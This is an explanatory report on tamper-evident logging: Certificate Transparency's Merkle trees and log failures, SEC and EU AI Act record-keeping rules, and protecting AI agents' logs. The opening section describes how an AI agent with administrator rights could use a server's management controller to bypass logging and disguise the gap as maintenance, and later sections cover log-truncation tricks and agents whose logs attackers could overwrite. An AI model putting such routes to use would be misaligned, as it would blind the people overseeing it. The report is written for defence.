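Most servers also contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, memory and software, usually has its own network connection, and keeps working when the main computer is switched off. Staff can use it from another building to restart a frozen server, view its screen, install a new operating system or update the low-level software that starts the machine.

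The controller runs beneath the main system, so the main system's permissions don't restrict it. An intruder who controls it could start the server from a different operating system without the file restrictions or the logging program. The main system's log would show only that the server had stopped for a while, which the intruder could pass off as routine maintenance. On many servers, a program with administrator rights can also send commands to the controller from inside the machine, so an AI agent with those rights may be able to reach it.

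Many manufacturers buy the controller's software from the same few suppliers. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let an attacker bypass the login in a widely used product from one of these suppliers, AMI. Three months later the US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first on the list to affect this kind of controller.

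AI data centres depend heavily on these controllers because their hardware fails so often. Meta reported that one training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. When a remote restart is enough, operators can avoid sending a technician to the machine. The servers are nearly identical, and a management network typically connects their controllers, so one flaw or stolen password could expose thousands of machines.

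Operators can keep the management network separate from the internet and the training network, and allow the controllers to install only signed software. They can also send a record of every management command to a log store that the people issuing the commands can't change. An attestation should cover the controller's software too, since otherwise a server could pass the check while an intruder controlled it through the controller. Apple applies this principle in Google's data centres, where it holds every layer of software, from the firmware up, to the same rules on publication and administrator access.

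## Certificate Transparency: a public log that can only grow

Apple lists its server software in a public log so that not even Apple can revise the list unnoticed. The method comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. By March 2021, these logs had recorded more than 12 billion certificates. Outsiders can check that a log has only grown, so they depend much less on the honesty of the company that runs it. The check uses a tree of hashes, but a chain of hashes is the simplest version of the idea.

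### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it. If d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on are the entries, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ dⱼ).

Changing d₁ changes Y₁, and therefore every hash after it. An auditor who wrote down the latest hash yesterday can recompute the chain from today's entries and check whether it still contains that hash.

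An auditor who kept no record of a log's earlier hashes has nothing to compare the current log with. Someone who holds the only copy of a 1,000-entry log can rewrite the tenth entry and recompute every hash from there on in a fraction of a second, producing a valid chain. They can also cut off the end without recomputing anything, because the first 900 entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain.

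One remedy is to put each entry somewhere an intruder can't reach. Cliff Stoll did this in the 1980s by attaching a printer to a networked computer while he was tracking an intruder. Cryptographers looked for a remedy that would work when the log has to stay on a machine an intruder might take over.

### Forward integrity

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a program computes from data and a secret key. Nobody can make a valid tag without the key. If the logging machine adds a tag to each entry, an intruder without the key can't recompute the chain. But the machine needs the key to make the tags, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key.

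In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed that the machine keep replacing its key and destroy the old one each time. An intruder then finds only the current key and can't use it to forge earlier tags. This property is called forward integrity, and Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits Bellare and Yee with first defining it for logs.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined the idea with a hash chain. The logging machine shares a starting key A₀ with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it computes a tag Zⱼ from the chain and the current key, then hashes the key to get the next one:

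Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).

It then erases Aⱼ. A hash can't be run backwards, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 and finds A₅₀₁ cannot work out A₅₀₀. To alter entry 200 convincingly, the intruder would need new tags for entries 200 to 500, but the machine has erased the keys for those entries. The trusted machine kept A₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag. The one small gap is that an entry has no protection if the intruder takes control after the machine writes it but before the machine replaces the key.

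Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged their scheme's limits. Once an intruder controls the machine, they can make it log whatever they want. Cryptography can reveal that entries are missing, but preventing deletion requires write-once storage or paper. Nobody can detect tampering until the logging machine contacts the trusted one. If the two had a fast and reliable connection, the logging machine could send every entry as it happened, and the scheme would be unnecessary.

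It also doesn't stop an intruder from cutting off the end of the log. Ma and Tsudik point out that someone who breaks in after entry 500 can delete entries 451 to 500 and leave a valid log that ends at entry 450. Unless the trusted machine knows how many entries to expect, it can't tell this log from one kept by a machine that had little to record. The last entries before a break-in are also the most likely to show how it happened.

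A second trick works when a reviewer asks the trusted machine to verify only the final tag, because the reviewer assumes it covers the whole chain. The intruder can rewrite old entries, recompute the chain, leave the old tags as they were, and make a valid final tag with the current key. The trusted machine detects the fraud only when it checks each tag separately.

Ma and Tsudik solve this by folding every new tag into a single running tag and erasing the individual ones. To cut the log back to entry 450, an intruder would need the running tag from that point, which the machine has overwritten. However, a reviewer who wants to check one entry has to verify the entire log.

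All these schemes assume that the logging machine can be trusted until somebody breaks in. They are little use against a dishonest owner, who can save a copy of A₀ on the first day and forge any entry later. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead assumes that nobody trusts the log's operator. In its design, the operator signs and publishes a hash of the whole log after every entry, and outside auditors keep these hashes and demand proof that each new version of the log only adds to the last.

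Proofs from a hash chain are large because an auditor has to go through every link between two points. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million took about 800 MB of data with a chain and 3 KB with Crosby and Wallach's tree.

### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Certificate Transparency uses nearly the same tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the current specification, define two kinds of hash. The hash of a single entry is

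hᵢ = H(0 ‖ dᵢ),

and each hash higher up covers the two below it:

H(1 ‖ left ‖ right).

The 0 and the 1 keep the two kinds apart. Without them, someone could join two hashes from inside the tree and pass off the result as an entry. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
                /          \
           h1-4              h5-8
          /    \            /    \
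       h1-2    h3-4      h5-6    h7-8
       /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
      h1  h2  h3  h4    h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement, called a tree head, commits the operator to all eight entries and their order.

Suppose an auditor has the tree head and wants proof that the log includes the third entry, d₃. The operator sends three hashes: h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈. The auditor then computes

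h₃ = H(0 ‖ d₃)

h₃₋₄ = H(1 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₋₄ = H(1 ‖ h₁₋₂ ‖ h₃₋₄)

root = H(1 ‖ h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈).

If the result matches the signed root, d₃ is in the log. The operator can't make up three hashes that lead from a false entry to the same root, because that would require finding different data with the same hash. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other seven entries.

Every extra level doubles the number of entries that the tree can hold, so an inclusion proof for a log of n entries needs at most

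⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, that makes 30 hashes. Each is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes 30 × 32 = 960 bytes, less than a short email. Real logs do reach this size. Cloudflare counts about 1.5 billion entries in one called Yeti2024, which would need 31 hashes.

The second kind of proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the auditor noted the root when the log had four entries. That old root is the hash h₁₋₄, which is now the left half of the tree. The operator sends one hash, h₅₋₈, and the auditor computes

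H(1 ‖ old root ‖ h₅₋₈).

If this matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered any of them, h₁₋₄ would have changed and the old root would not be part of the new tree.

A consistency proof is this short only because four entries fill half of the tree exactly. If the auditor's old root covered three entries, the operator would have to send h₃, h₄, h₁₋₂ and h₅₋₈. The auditor would use h₁₋₂ and h₃ to rebuild the old root, and all four to rebuild the new one. In general, the proof needs no more than

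⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes,

or 31 for about a billion entries.

Consistency proofs can also reveal that entries were removed from the end of a log. If an operator signs a tree head for eight entries, cuts the log back to six, and then adds different entries until it has more than eight, no proof can show that the new tree head extends the old one. But this works only if somebody has kept the old head and asks for the proof. Crosby and Wallach likewise say that a log nobody examines isn't tamper-evident.

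Their tree also lets a log server delete old events under a rule agreed in advance and prove that it deleted nothing else. That would suit the training-data ledgers that NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend, since developers may have to delete some material from them.

### How the web uses it

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a statement that a particular public key belongs to the bank's domain name. A company called a certification authority signs it. Browsers trust many authorities and generally accept a certificate from any of them for any domain. So one careless or hacked authority can issue a certificate for a bank it has never dealt with, and anyone who holds the matching private key can impersonate that bank. The bank sees none of this, and Ayer (2021) writes in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that such certificates usually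 went unnoticed before Certificate Transparency.

An authority now sends a preliminary version of each certificate to several logs before issuing it. Each log returns a receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry. The authority places the receipts inside the finished certificate, and the browser checks them when it connects. Authorities submit most entries, but anyone may submit a certificate. The logs reject certificates that don't lead back to a recognised authority, because somebody could otherwise flood them with junk.

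Monitors are services that download every new entry and look for suspicious certificates. A bank can have a monitor alert it to any new certificate for its domain, and can ask the authority to revoke one it never requested. Browser makers have stopped trusting several authorities because of what people found in the logs. The logs don't prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate, but they make it visible to the domain's owner, the only party certain to recognise it as false.

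Authorities take part because browsers leave them little choice. Chrome has required logging for certificates issued after April 2018. According to Certificate Transparency's website, Chrome and Safari both require at least two receipts, and more for certificates that last longer. When Ayer described the rules in 2021, a 180-day certificate needed two, and the three-year certificates that authorities once sold had needed five. At least one receipt also had to come from a log that the browser still approved on the day the user visited the site.

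A receipt is weaker than an inclusion proof because it shows only that the operator has agreed to add the certificate. A dishonest operator could issue the receipt and then leave the certificate out. Browsers accept receipts because waiting for a proof would delay the connection. The proof can come later, and an operator who cannot supply it is shown to have broken a signed commitment.

For years Chrome addressed this risk by requiring one receipt from a log run by Google, which protected users only as far as they could trust Google. Chrome began auditing receipts from any log in March 2021 and dropped the requirement in April 2022 (Ristić, 2022, *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*).

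### Two versions of one log

An operator could also keep two trees, showing one with a false certificate only to the person under attack and one without it to everyone else. Both trees are properly built and grow by addition alone, so every inclusion proof and consistency proof succeeds. This split-view problem resembles the split-view poisoning of datasets, except that here the operator shows different people different things. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it defeats the checks in their specification, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

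The two trees can never merge again. No consistency proof can connect a tree head in one to a tree head in the other, so the operator has to permanently prevent the two audiences from exchanging tree heads. If a member of one audience ever does so with a member of the other, they will hold two signed heads that contradict each other, which is proof of misconduct that anybody can verify. Exchanging tree heads for this purpose is known as gossip. It works only if the heads reach someone honest, and Crosby and Wallach assume at least one auditor who can't be corrupted.

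Witnesses do this comparison routinely. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a proof that the two are consistent and signs only if the proof is valid. Users ignore any tree head that lacks enough witness signatures. A witness has to store only one root hash and one tree size per log.

An honest witness will sign at most one of two conflicting versions, while a dishonest one may sign both. Suppose there are n witnesses, d of them dishonest, and users require q signatures. The operator needs q signatures on each version, 2q in all, and can collect at most (n − d) + 2d = n + d. So a split view requires

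d ≥ 2q − n.

With five witnesses, this gives:

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring only two signatures gives no protection, because the operator can show one version to two honest witnesses and the other version to two more. Four seems a sensible choice, though two broken servers would then hold up every new tree head. As with two-person approval, if one company hosts all five witnesses, they may give no more protection than a single witness.

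The specification doesn't include these remedies. Browsers have instead relied on receipts from more than one log, so that a dishonest operator can't hide a certificate alone.

### May 2020: a signing key that may have been stolen

On 3 May 2020 DigiCert, a certification authority that also runs logs, announced that an intruder had compromised the signing key of its CT2 log. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) gives the company's account. DigiCert managed CT2's servers with Salt, a program that lets administrators control many machines from one central computer. A newly disclosed flaw let anyone who could reach that computer send it commands without logging in. CT2's central computer was open to the entire internet because the hosting company had offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log years before.

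The intruder could have used the central computer to get the signing key. Rowley doubted this had happened, since the intruder was openly running other programs on the servers and seemed not to realise what they could access. But DigiCert couldn't prove whether the key had been stolen, so it assumed that it had. Another participant asked whether Salt kept a record of outside commands, but nobody answered.

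A monitor could not have detected this, because copying a key changes no entries and leaves every hash and proof valid. A thief could not have altered certificates that monitors had already downloaded, but could have signed receipts for certificates that never entered the log, or signed a second version of the tree. DigiCert identified the last tree head from before the break-in, at 5 p.m. local time on 2 May, and warned that receipts for anything newer were suspect.

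The damage stopped there because of decisions that others had made earlier. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) announced that Chrome would retire the log from 19 May. Existing receipts from a retired log still count towards the total a certificate needs, but the certificate must also have a receipt from a log in good standing. Every affected certificate had one. Removing CT2 from Chrome would have made millions of certificates fail.

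One reader noticed that Chrome's cut-off came about a day after the break-in, so Chrome would still count receipts from the hours when an intruder might have held the key. O'Brien replied that an earlier date would have broken legitimate certificates without protecting anyone, because the second receipt already provided the protection. That is a good answer for a system with many logs, but a company that keeps a single behaviour log would have no second receipt.

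DigiCert (2020) added that it had planned to stop signing with CT2 on 1 May, the day before the break-in, but postponed it. Its other logs ran on separate infrastructure and were safe, so the weak point was the maintenance channel of an old system that was about to close. Keeping the key in a hardware module that signs data without revealing it would have prevented the key's theft, but an intruder could still have used the module to sign data while controlling the server.

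### June 2021: one wrong bit

Cryptographic checks caught the second failure at once, and as far as anyone knows, it involved no intruder. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service raised an alert about another DigiCert log, Yeti2022. The service had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that didn't match the one the log had signed. Google's monitoring found the same problem.

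Ayer traced it to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was missing from the tree. DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the log signed the tree head. So Ayer took the correct hash, flipped each of its 256 bits in turn, and found one of the results in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed a single 0 or 1 in the computer's memory.

DigiCert can't repair this. It would have to either find data whose hash equals the damaged value, which a secure hash rules out, or change the tree to match the entry. Changing the tree would mean signing a second, different root for a size it had already signed, which is what a dishonest operator would do. In an earlier case, Andrew Ayer wrote in his report to the mailing list that the operator of Nimbus2018 could correct the entries it was serving because the tree itself was sound.

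Chrome retired Yeti2022 with effect from 21 July, and *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) stressed that there was no evidence of any fault by DigiCert. No website stopped working, for the same reason as in 2020. Yeti2022 was the eighth log to fail, by Ayer's count, and none of the failures had affected web users.

A failed check normally can't distinguish an accident from an attack, and Chrome's policy is to treat both as deliberate. This case was unusual because the damage was so small. If someone had replaced the certificate with another one, about half of the 256 bits in its hash would have changed. The chance that only one would change is

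256 / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻²⁴⁸,

which is effectively zero. So nobody had swapped the certificate. The calculation can't exclude sabotage, though, since a person with access to the server could flip one bit on purpose. Strict tamper-evidence makes a log easy to ruin, and someone who wants to discredit a record may be as happy to ruin it as to edit it. Keeping each entry in several logs, under different operators, protects against both.

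Routine maintenance has also caused problems. Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, reports that a database migration in December 2021 caused a log to serve some entries with timestamps days or weeks too late. Nobody noticed this particular effect until the following year. In October 2022, Chrome retired two more of DigiCert's Yeti logs after database failures that the company could not recover from (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*).

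### The logs in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the logs were growing faster than some monitors could read them. Westerbaan (2025), in *Problems monitoring Yeti2025*, reported in April that his monitor was about 100 million entries behind. The log's operator limited how quickly any one internet address could download, so the monitor managed about 70 entries a second when it needed about 120. A false certificate that entered the log that day would have waited

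100,000,000 / 70 ≈ 1.4 million seconds,

or more than 16 days, before this monitor reached it, and the delay was growing. Some participants suggested downloading from several addresses at once. Westerbaan objected that monitors shouldn't have to, and another participant agreed. A log can be public and correct and still give late warnings.

Newer logs address this by storing the tree as fixed blocks, called tiles. A full tile never changes, so an ordinary web cache can store it and serve it to every monitor. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* argues that this makes logs easier and cheaper to run, which should encourage more organisations to run them. The move to tiles was still under way in June 2025, when *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025), a developer discussion, pointed to software for both the old and new interfaces.

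A proposed successor to today's certificates would build witnesses into the system. Each certification authority would keep its own log of everything it issues, and other parties would check that log and add their signatures to the authority's. A certificate would consist of these signatures and an inclusion proof, so an unlogged certificate could not exist. The proposal would also let operators drop entries that expired long ago, which would be useful for today's billion-entry logs.

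Researchers have also used the tree for records of what AI agents do, including in *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026).

### False entries and missing ones

A Merkle tree, like any append-only log, preserves false entries as well as true ones. In Certificate Transparency, domain owners can spot false entries because they know which certificates they requested. Where no outsider has that kind of knowledge, a false entry can go unchallenged.

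The tree also cannot show that every event was entered, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. Certificate Transparency gets close to completeness because browsers reject certificates without receipts, which makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless. An attacker can still keep a false certificate out of every log if the target uses software that does not check for receipts.

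## Laws on record-keeping: US brokers and the EU AI Act

Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency, but a company's records of its own conduct usually have no outside check, so governments sometimes impose one by law. The US has had such a law for stockbrokers for decades, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require logs from AI systems used for sensitive purposes. The US rule specifies how brokers must protect their records from changes, while the AI Act leaves the method of protection almost entirely open.

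### From optical disks to audit trails

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, applies Rule 17a-4 to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep all communications about their business for at least three years and daily records of their trades for at least six.

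When the SEC let brokers store these records electronically in 1997, most electronic archives used optical disks. The SEC had proposed that the disks be impossible to rewrite or erase, that the equipment automatically check each recording, and that a second disk hold a copy (Federal Register, 1997).

By 2003 brokers wanted to use ordinary magnetic disks, which a computer can rewrite. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) allowed them only if built-in hardware and software codes blocked every change until the retention period ended and nobody could turn the codes off. Passwords and approval procedures didn't qualify, because they only make a change less likely. Hashes alone didn't qualify either, because they can reveal a change but can't restore the original record.

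The SEC also wanted senior managers to approve the retention settings, since a system set to lock records for three days instead of three years protects very little. It advised firms to permanently keep any record that arrives without an expiry date. In 2019 it accepted software-only locks.

Brokers disliked the rule from early on. Scott Kursman, a lawyer for their trade association, told Computerworld that write-once devices don't stop anyone from changing a document before it reaches the archive. He was right, but the policies and procedures the association wanted instead of write-once storage don't stop a determined insider either.

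Cost was the more persistent complaint. Brokers' everyday systems change with every trade, so many firms ran a separate write-once archive purely to comply. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) acknowledges that SEC staff typically asked for records from these archives, which were hard to search, only when they suspected that someone had altered a record. Arguably, such an archive exists for those cases, because a firm that edits its everyday records risks a later comparison with the archived copies.

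Since May 2023, brokers have instead been able to use a system that allows changes and deletions, as long as it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail from which the firm can re-create the original. If a clerk changes the price in a stored trade record from $50 to $55, the trail must show the old price, the time of the change and the clerk's identity.

In 2017, trade associations asked for a looser standard that would require firms to have only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because examiners can test an audit trail more easily, by picking any altered record and asking for the original.

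The audit trail only has to cover final records. A broker's list of the day's trades may change thousands of times before evening, and the SEC doesn't require a history of those changes. It removed a phrase about "interim iterations" from the draft rule to make this clear.

The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as effectively as write-once storage, but whether it does depends on who controls the trail. An operator who can edit both a record and its history can make a false record look untouched, which the locks in a write-once system should prevent. The SEC allows firms to combine the two methods and suggests that write-once storage may suit emails, which firms have no good reason to edit after sending.

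To guard against firms refusing to open their archives, the rule also requires either an outside party or a senior executive with access to the system to promise in writing to supply records to regulators.

### Retention locks in cloud storage

Companies that rent storage from a cloud provider can buy write-once storage as a setting. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes Amazon's version, which attaches a date to each stored file and refuses to delete the file before then. It has two modes:

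| | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who can delete a file early | anyone with a special permission | no user, including the root user, who has full control of the account |
| Who can shorten the retention period | anyone with the same permission | no user |
| Remaining way to remove the file | use the permission | delete the whole account |

Governance mode mostly prevents accidents by people who lack permission to override it. For people who have that permission, Amazon's web console adds the override to each request by default, so an ordinary click on "delete" succeeds. The SEC would probably have rejected this mode in 2003 for the same reason it rejected passwords. AWS suggests testing settings in governance mode before switching to compliance mode. This is sensible because a company that typed 70 years instead of 7 in compliance mode would have to keep the files for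 70 years or close its account.

Compliance mode is much stronger, but a person who can close the account can still destroy the archive. People should not control the account that holds logs of their own conduct. The lock is also logical isolation that depends on Amazon's software, so customers have to trust Amazon's maintenance staff.

A lock applies to one version of a file, so someone can still save a new version under the same name. Anyone who opens the file in the usual way will then see the new version. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, because the service adds a marker that hides the locked version. The locked version still exists, but an investigator has to know to look for older versions.

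A retention period set on an individual file overrides the default for the whole store, so a program with permission to set these periods could give its own log entries a very short one. An administrator can prevent this by setting a minimum period.

Sometimes a company has to keep records longer than planned, for example after a subpoena. Amazon offers a "legal hold" for this, which has no end date. Anyone with the relevant permission can lift the hold, so extending the retention period in compliance mode is safer when the company knows how long it will need the records.

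### Business on WhatsApp

The most expensive violations of Rule 17a-4 involved messages that never entered the archive, so none of these locks would have prevented them. Finance Magnates reports that brokers' staff discussed business on WhatsApp and in personal text messages. JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid the SEC $125 million in December 2021 and admitted that its supervisors had also done this, including people responsible for enforcing the firm's ban on the practice.

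In an April 2026 statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC said it had brought 95 actions over these "off-channel" messages since its 2022 fiscal year, which began in October 2021. The penalties totaled $2.3 billion, or about $24 million per action. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, a law firm's analysis from July 2026, mentions only "over $1.1 billion", less than half the SEC's figure.

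In the same statement, the SEC, by then under new leadership, disowned the campaign, saying that the cases had identified no direct harm to investors and had misused the agency's resources. A month earlier, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda had told investment advisers that the agency would no longer prioritise cases that involve only off-channel messages, according to Nicodemus (2026). But the SEC has not undone the earlier penalties. Holland & Knight (2025) report that several firms asked to change their settlements after others had obtained better terms, and that the SEC refused.

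The lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none, because the messages that might have revealed it are missing from the archives. In 2003 the SEC called these records the primary means of monitoring whether brokers obey the law, including the rules against fraud. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* argues that the penalties made firms take record-keeping more seriously.

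The critics have a better case on the rule's wording. Brokers must keep messages that relate to their "business as such", a phrase that dates from 1961 and the SEC has never defined, as Sidley points out. It isn't clear whether a text about being late for a client meeting counts. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (October 2025), SIFMA, the industry's main trade association, asked the SEC to clarify which messages firms have to keep and to protect firms that follow set procedures from penalties. The SEC scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October 2026, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The existing duty was still in force when the SEC published its agenda in July.

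### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

The AI Act's logging duties cover "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for screening job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams and assisting the police, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. The act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced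 a match, and who verified the result.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short compared with the three years required of US brokers. If a rejected job applicant learns after eight months that a hiring system may have discriminated, the company may already have deleted the log. A court could decide, however, that a longer period would have suited the system's purpose.

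None of these articles requires the logs to be tamper-proof or even tamper-evident, and none has an equivalent of the SEC's requirement for write-once storage or an audit trail. A provider who stored the logs in an ordinary file that any administrator could edit would seem to satisfy their wording. One could argue that a log serves the "traceability" that Article 12 aims at only if nobody has altered it, but the text sets no standard that an inspector could test.

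Other articles of the EU AI Act offer some protection against tampering. Under Article 21, authorities can demand access to the logs. Article 99 allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. After a serious incident, Article 73 forbids a provider to alter the system in ways that could affect the investigation until it has informed the authorities. A company that edits a log and hands it over as genuine therefore breaks the law, but the act doesn't require any of the safeguards that would expose the edit.

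| | SEC Rule 17a-4 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to keep records | broker-dealers | providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they keep | business messages, trade records and other documents | events that the system logs automatically |
| Minimum period | three years for messages, six for trade records | six months |
| Protection against changes | write-once storage or a full audit trail | none specified |

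The act is more explicit about training data. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components, and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate". It doesn't prescribe specific measures such as hashes or signatures.

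The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outsider who buys a lapsed domain better than an employee with access to the training run. But the sentence on data poisoning doesn't repeat the phrase, so a regulator could reasonably expect a provider to guard against insiders too. The phrase clearly excludes a company that alters its own logs, which is the case Rule 17a-4 was designed for.

### Dates and technical standards

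Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. Its proposal linked the start date to the completion of those standards. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU preferred fixed dates, and in May 2026 they agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems used for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system on the market before its date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

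The standards matter because the articles are general. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the act. A logging standard could supply the missing requirements on tampering. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in late 2025. Standards are voluntary, so a provider may comply in another way.

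Even after 2027, the logging articles will not cover much of the activity that matters to AI developers. A general coding agent is not high-risk just because it is powerful. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. This exemption covers most training runs and internal experiments.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

A behaviour log often contains personal data, such as a job applicant's CV or a question about someone's illness. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask a company to erase data about them. If the company has locked the log in compliance mode for three years, it can't delete one person's entries without closing the account.

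The right to erasure doesn't apply where EU law or the law of a member state obliges a company to keep the data, so a company should be able to refuse to erase logs during the six months for which the AI Act makes it keep them. To keep them longer, it needs another justification, such as a pending legal claim. SEC Rule 17a-4 is US law, so a US broker with European customers can't rely on the legal-obligation exception for the records that the rule makes it keep.

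One common solution is to keep the personal data in an ordinary database and put only a hash of each entry in the permanent log. If someone asks for their data to be erased, the company deletes the entry from the database. The log still shows that an entry existed at that point in the sequence, but no longer reveals its contents.

A plain hash can give the contents away if there are few possibilities. Suppose an entry consists of a ten-digit phone number. There are at most 10¹⁰ such numbers, and a computer that tries a billion hashes per second would get through them all in

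10¹⁰ / 10⁹ = 10 seconds.

To prevent this, the company adds a long random value to each entry before hashing it and stores that value only in the database. Once it deletes the entry and the value together, nobody can test guesses against the hash. Without this precaution, a hash may well still count as personal data, according to draft guidelines on blockchains that European data protection authorities issued in April 2025.

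The hash-only method would not satisfy the write-once option in Rule 17a-4, because the original would be stored in a database where someone could delete it. The SEC rejected hashes as a substitute in 2003 for this reason. The method would be compatible with the AI Act's logging articles if the company kept the database entries for the required period.

The other common solution is to encrypt the data and later destroy the key. The company gives each person a separate key, encrypts that person's entries with it and writes the encrypted text to the permanent log. It keeps the keys elsewhere, in storage that allows deletion. After an erasure request, it destroys the person's key, which makes the entries unreadable. The log itself doesn't change, so every hash still matches. A broker could use this method too, as long as it kept each key until the retention period ended.

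Erasing a person's data by destroying their encryption key works only if the company destroys every copy, including those in backups. The method also suits bank accounts better than conversations. One message to an AI system may mention five people, so destroying one person's key would either erase too much or leave that person's name readable with someone else's key. The encrypted text also remains in storage, so a future method of breaking the encryption could expose it. In 2018, France's data protection authority accepted that such cryptographic methods can come close to the effect of erasure, but did not declare them equivalent.

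With both methods, an administrator who wants to hide what an AI system did could delete the database entry or destroy the key and blame a privacy request that nobody made. The company can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each erasure, and by recording in the permanent log when the erasure happened, who approved it and which request it answered. The log entry has to identify the request by a number rather than a name, or it will permanently record the person who asked to be forgotten.

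## Logs of AI agents: keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The EU AI Act leaves companies to decide how to protect their logs. For many AI agents in 2026, the log is a text file on the machine where the agent works, and the agent can use its tools to change it like any other file. A safer design sends each entry to a separate system before the agent acts. Most parts of this design are standard in computer security, but they can't guarantee that every action is logged.

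### Log files that agents can overwrite

OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can work with their files, email and online accounts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested it and three similar agents. The paper reports that most such agents keep a simple text log, which a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. In the tests, an attacker who could only send messages to the agent gained write access to the logs of three of the four agents, including IronClaw, whose developers had made security a main goal.

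The researchers used the recommended default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries. They left out coding agents such as Claude Code, whose makers control the environment more tightly, so the result applies mainly to agents that people install and extend themselves. A better model would probably not fix the problem, since most of the attacks still worked when the team repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5.

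On Linux, an administrator can partly protect a log by marking the file as append-only. Programs can then add to the end of the file but can't rewrite, rename or delete it. Only a program with administrator rights can remove the mark, so this stops an agent that runs under an ordinary account, but not one given administrator rights to install software. The mark also blocks log rotation, which renames a full log file and starts a new one. To allow rotation, administrators often use a script that briefly removes the mark, but this also creates a way to alter the log.

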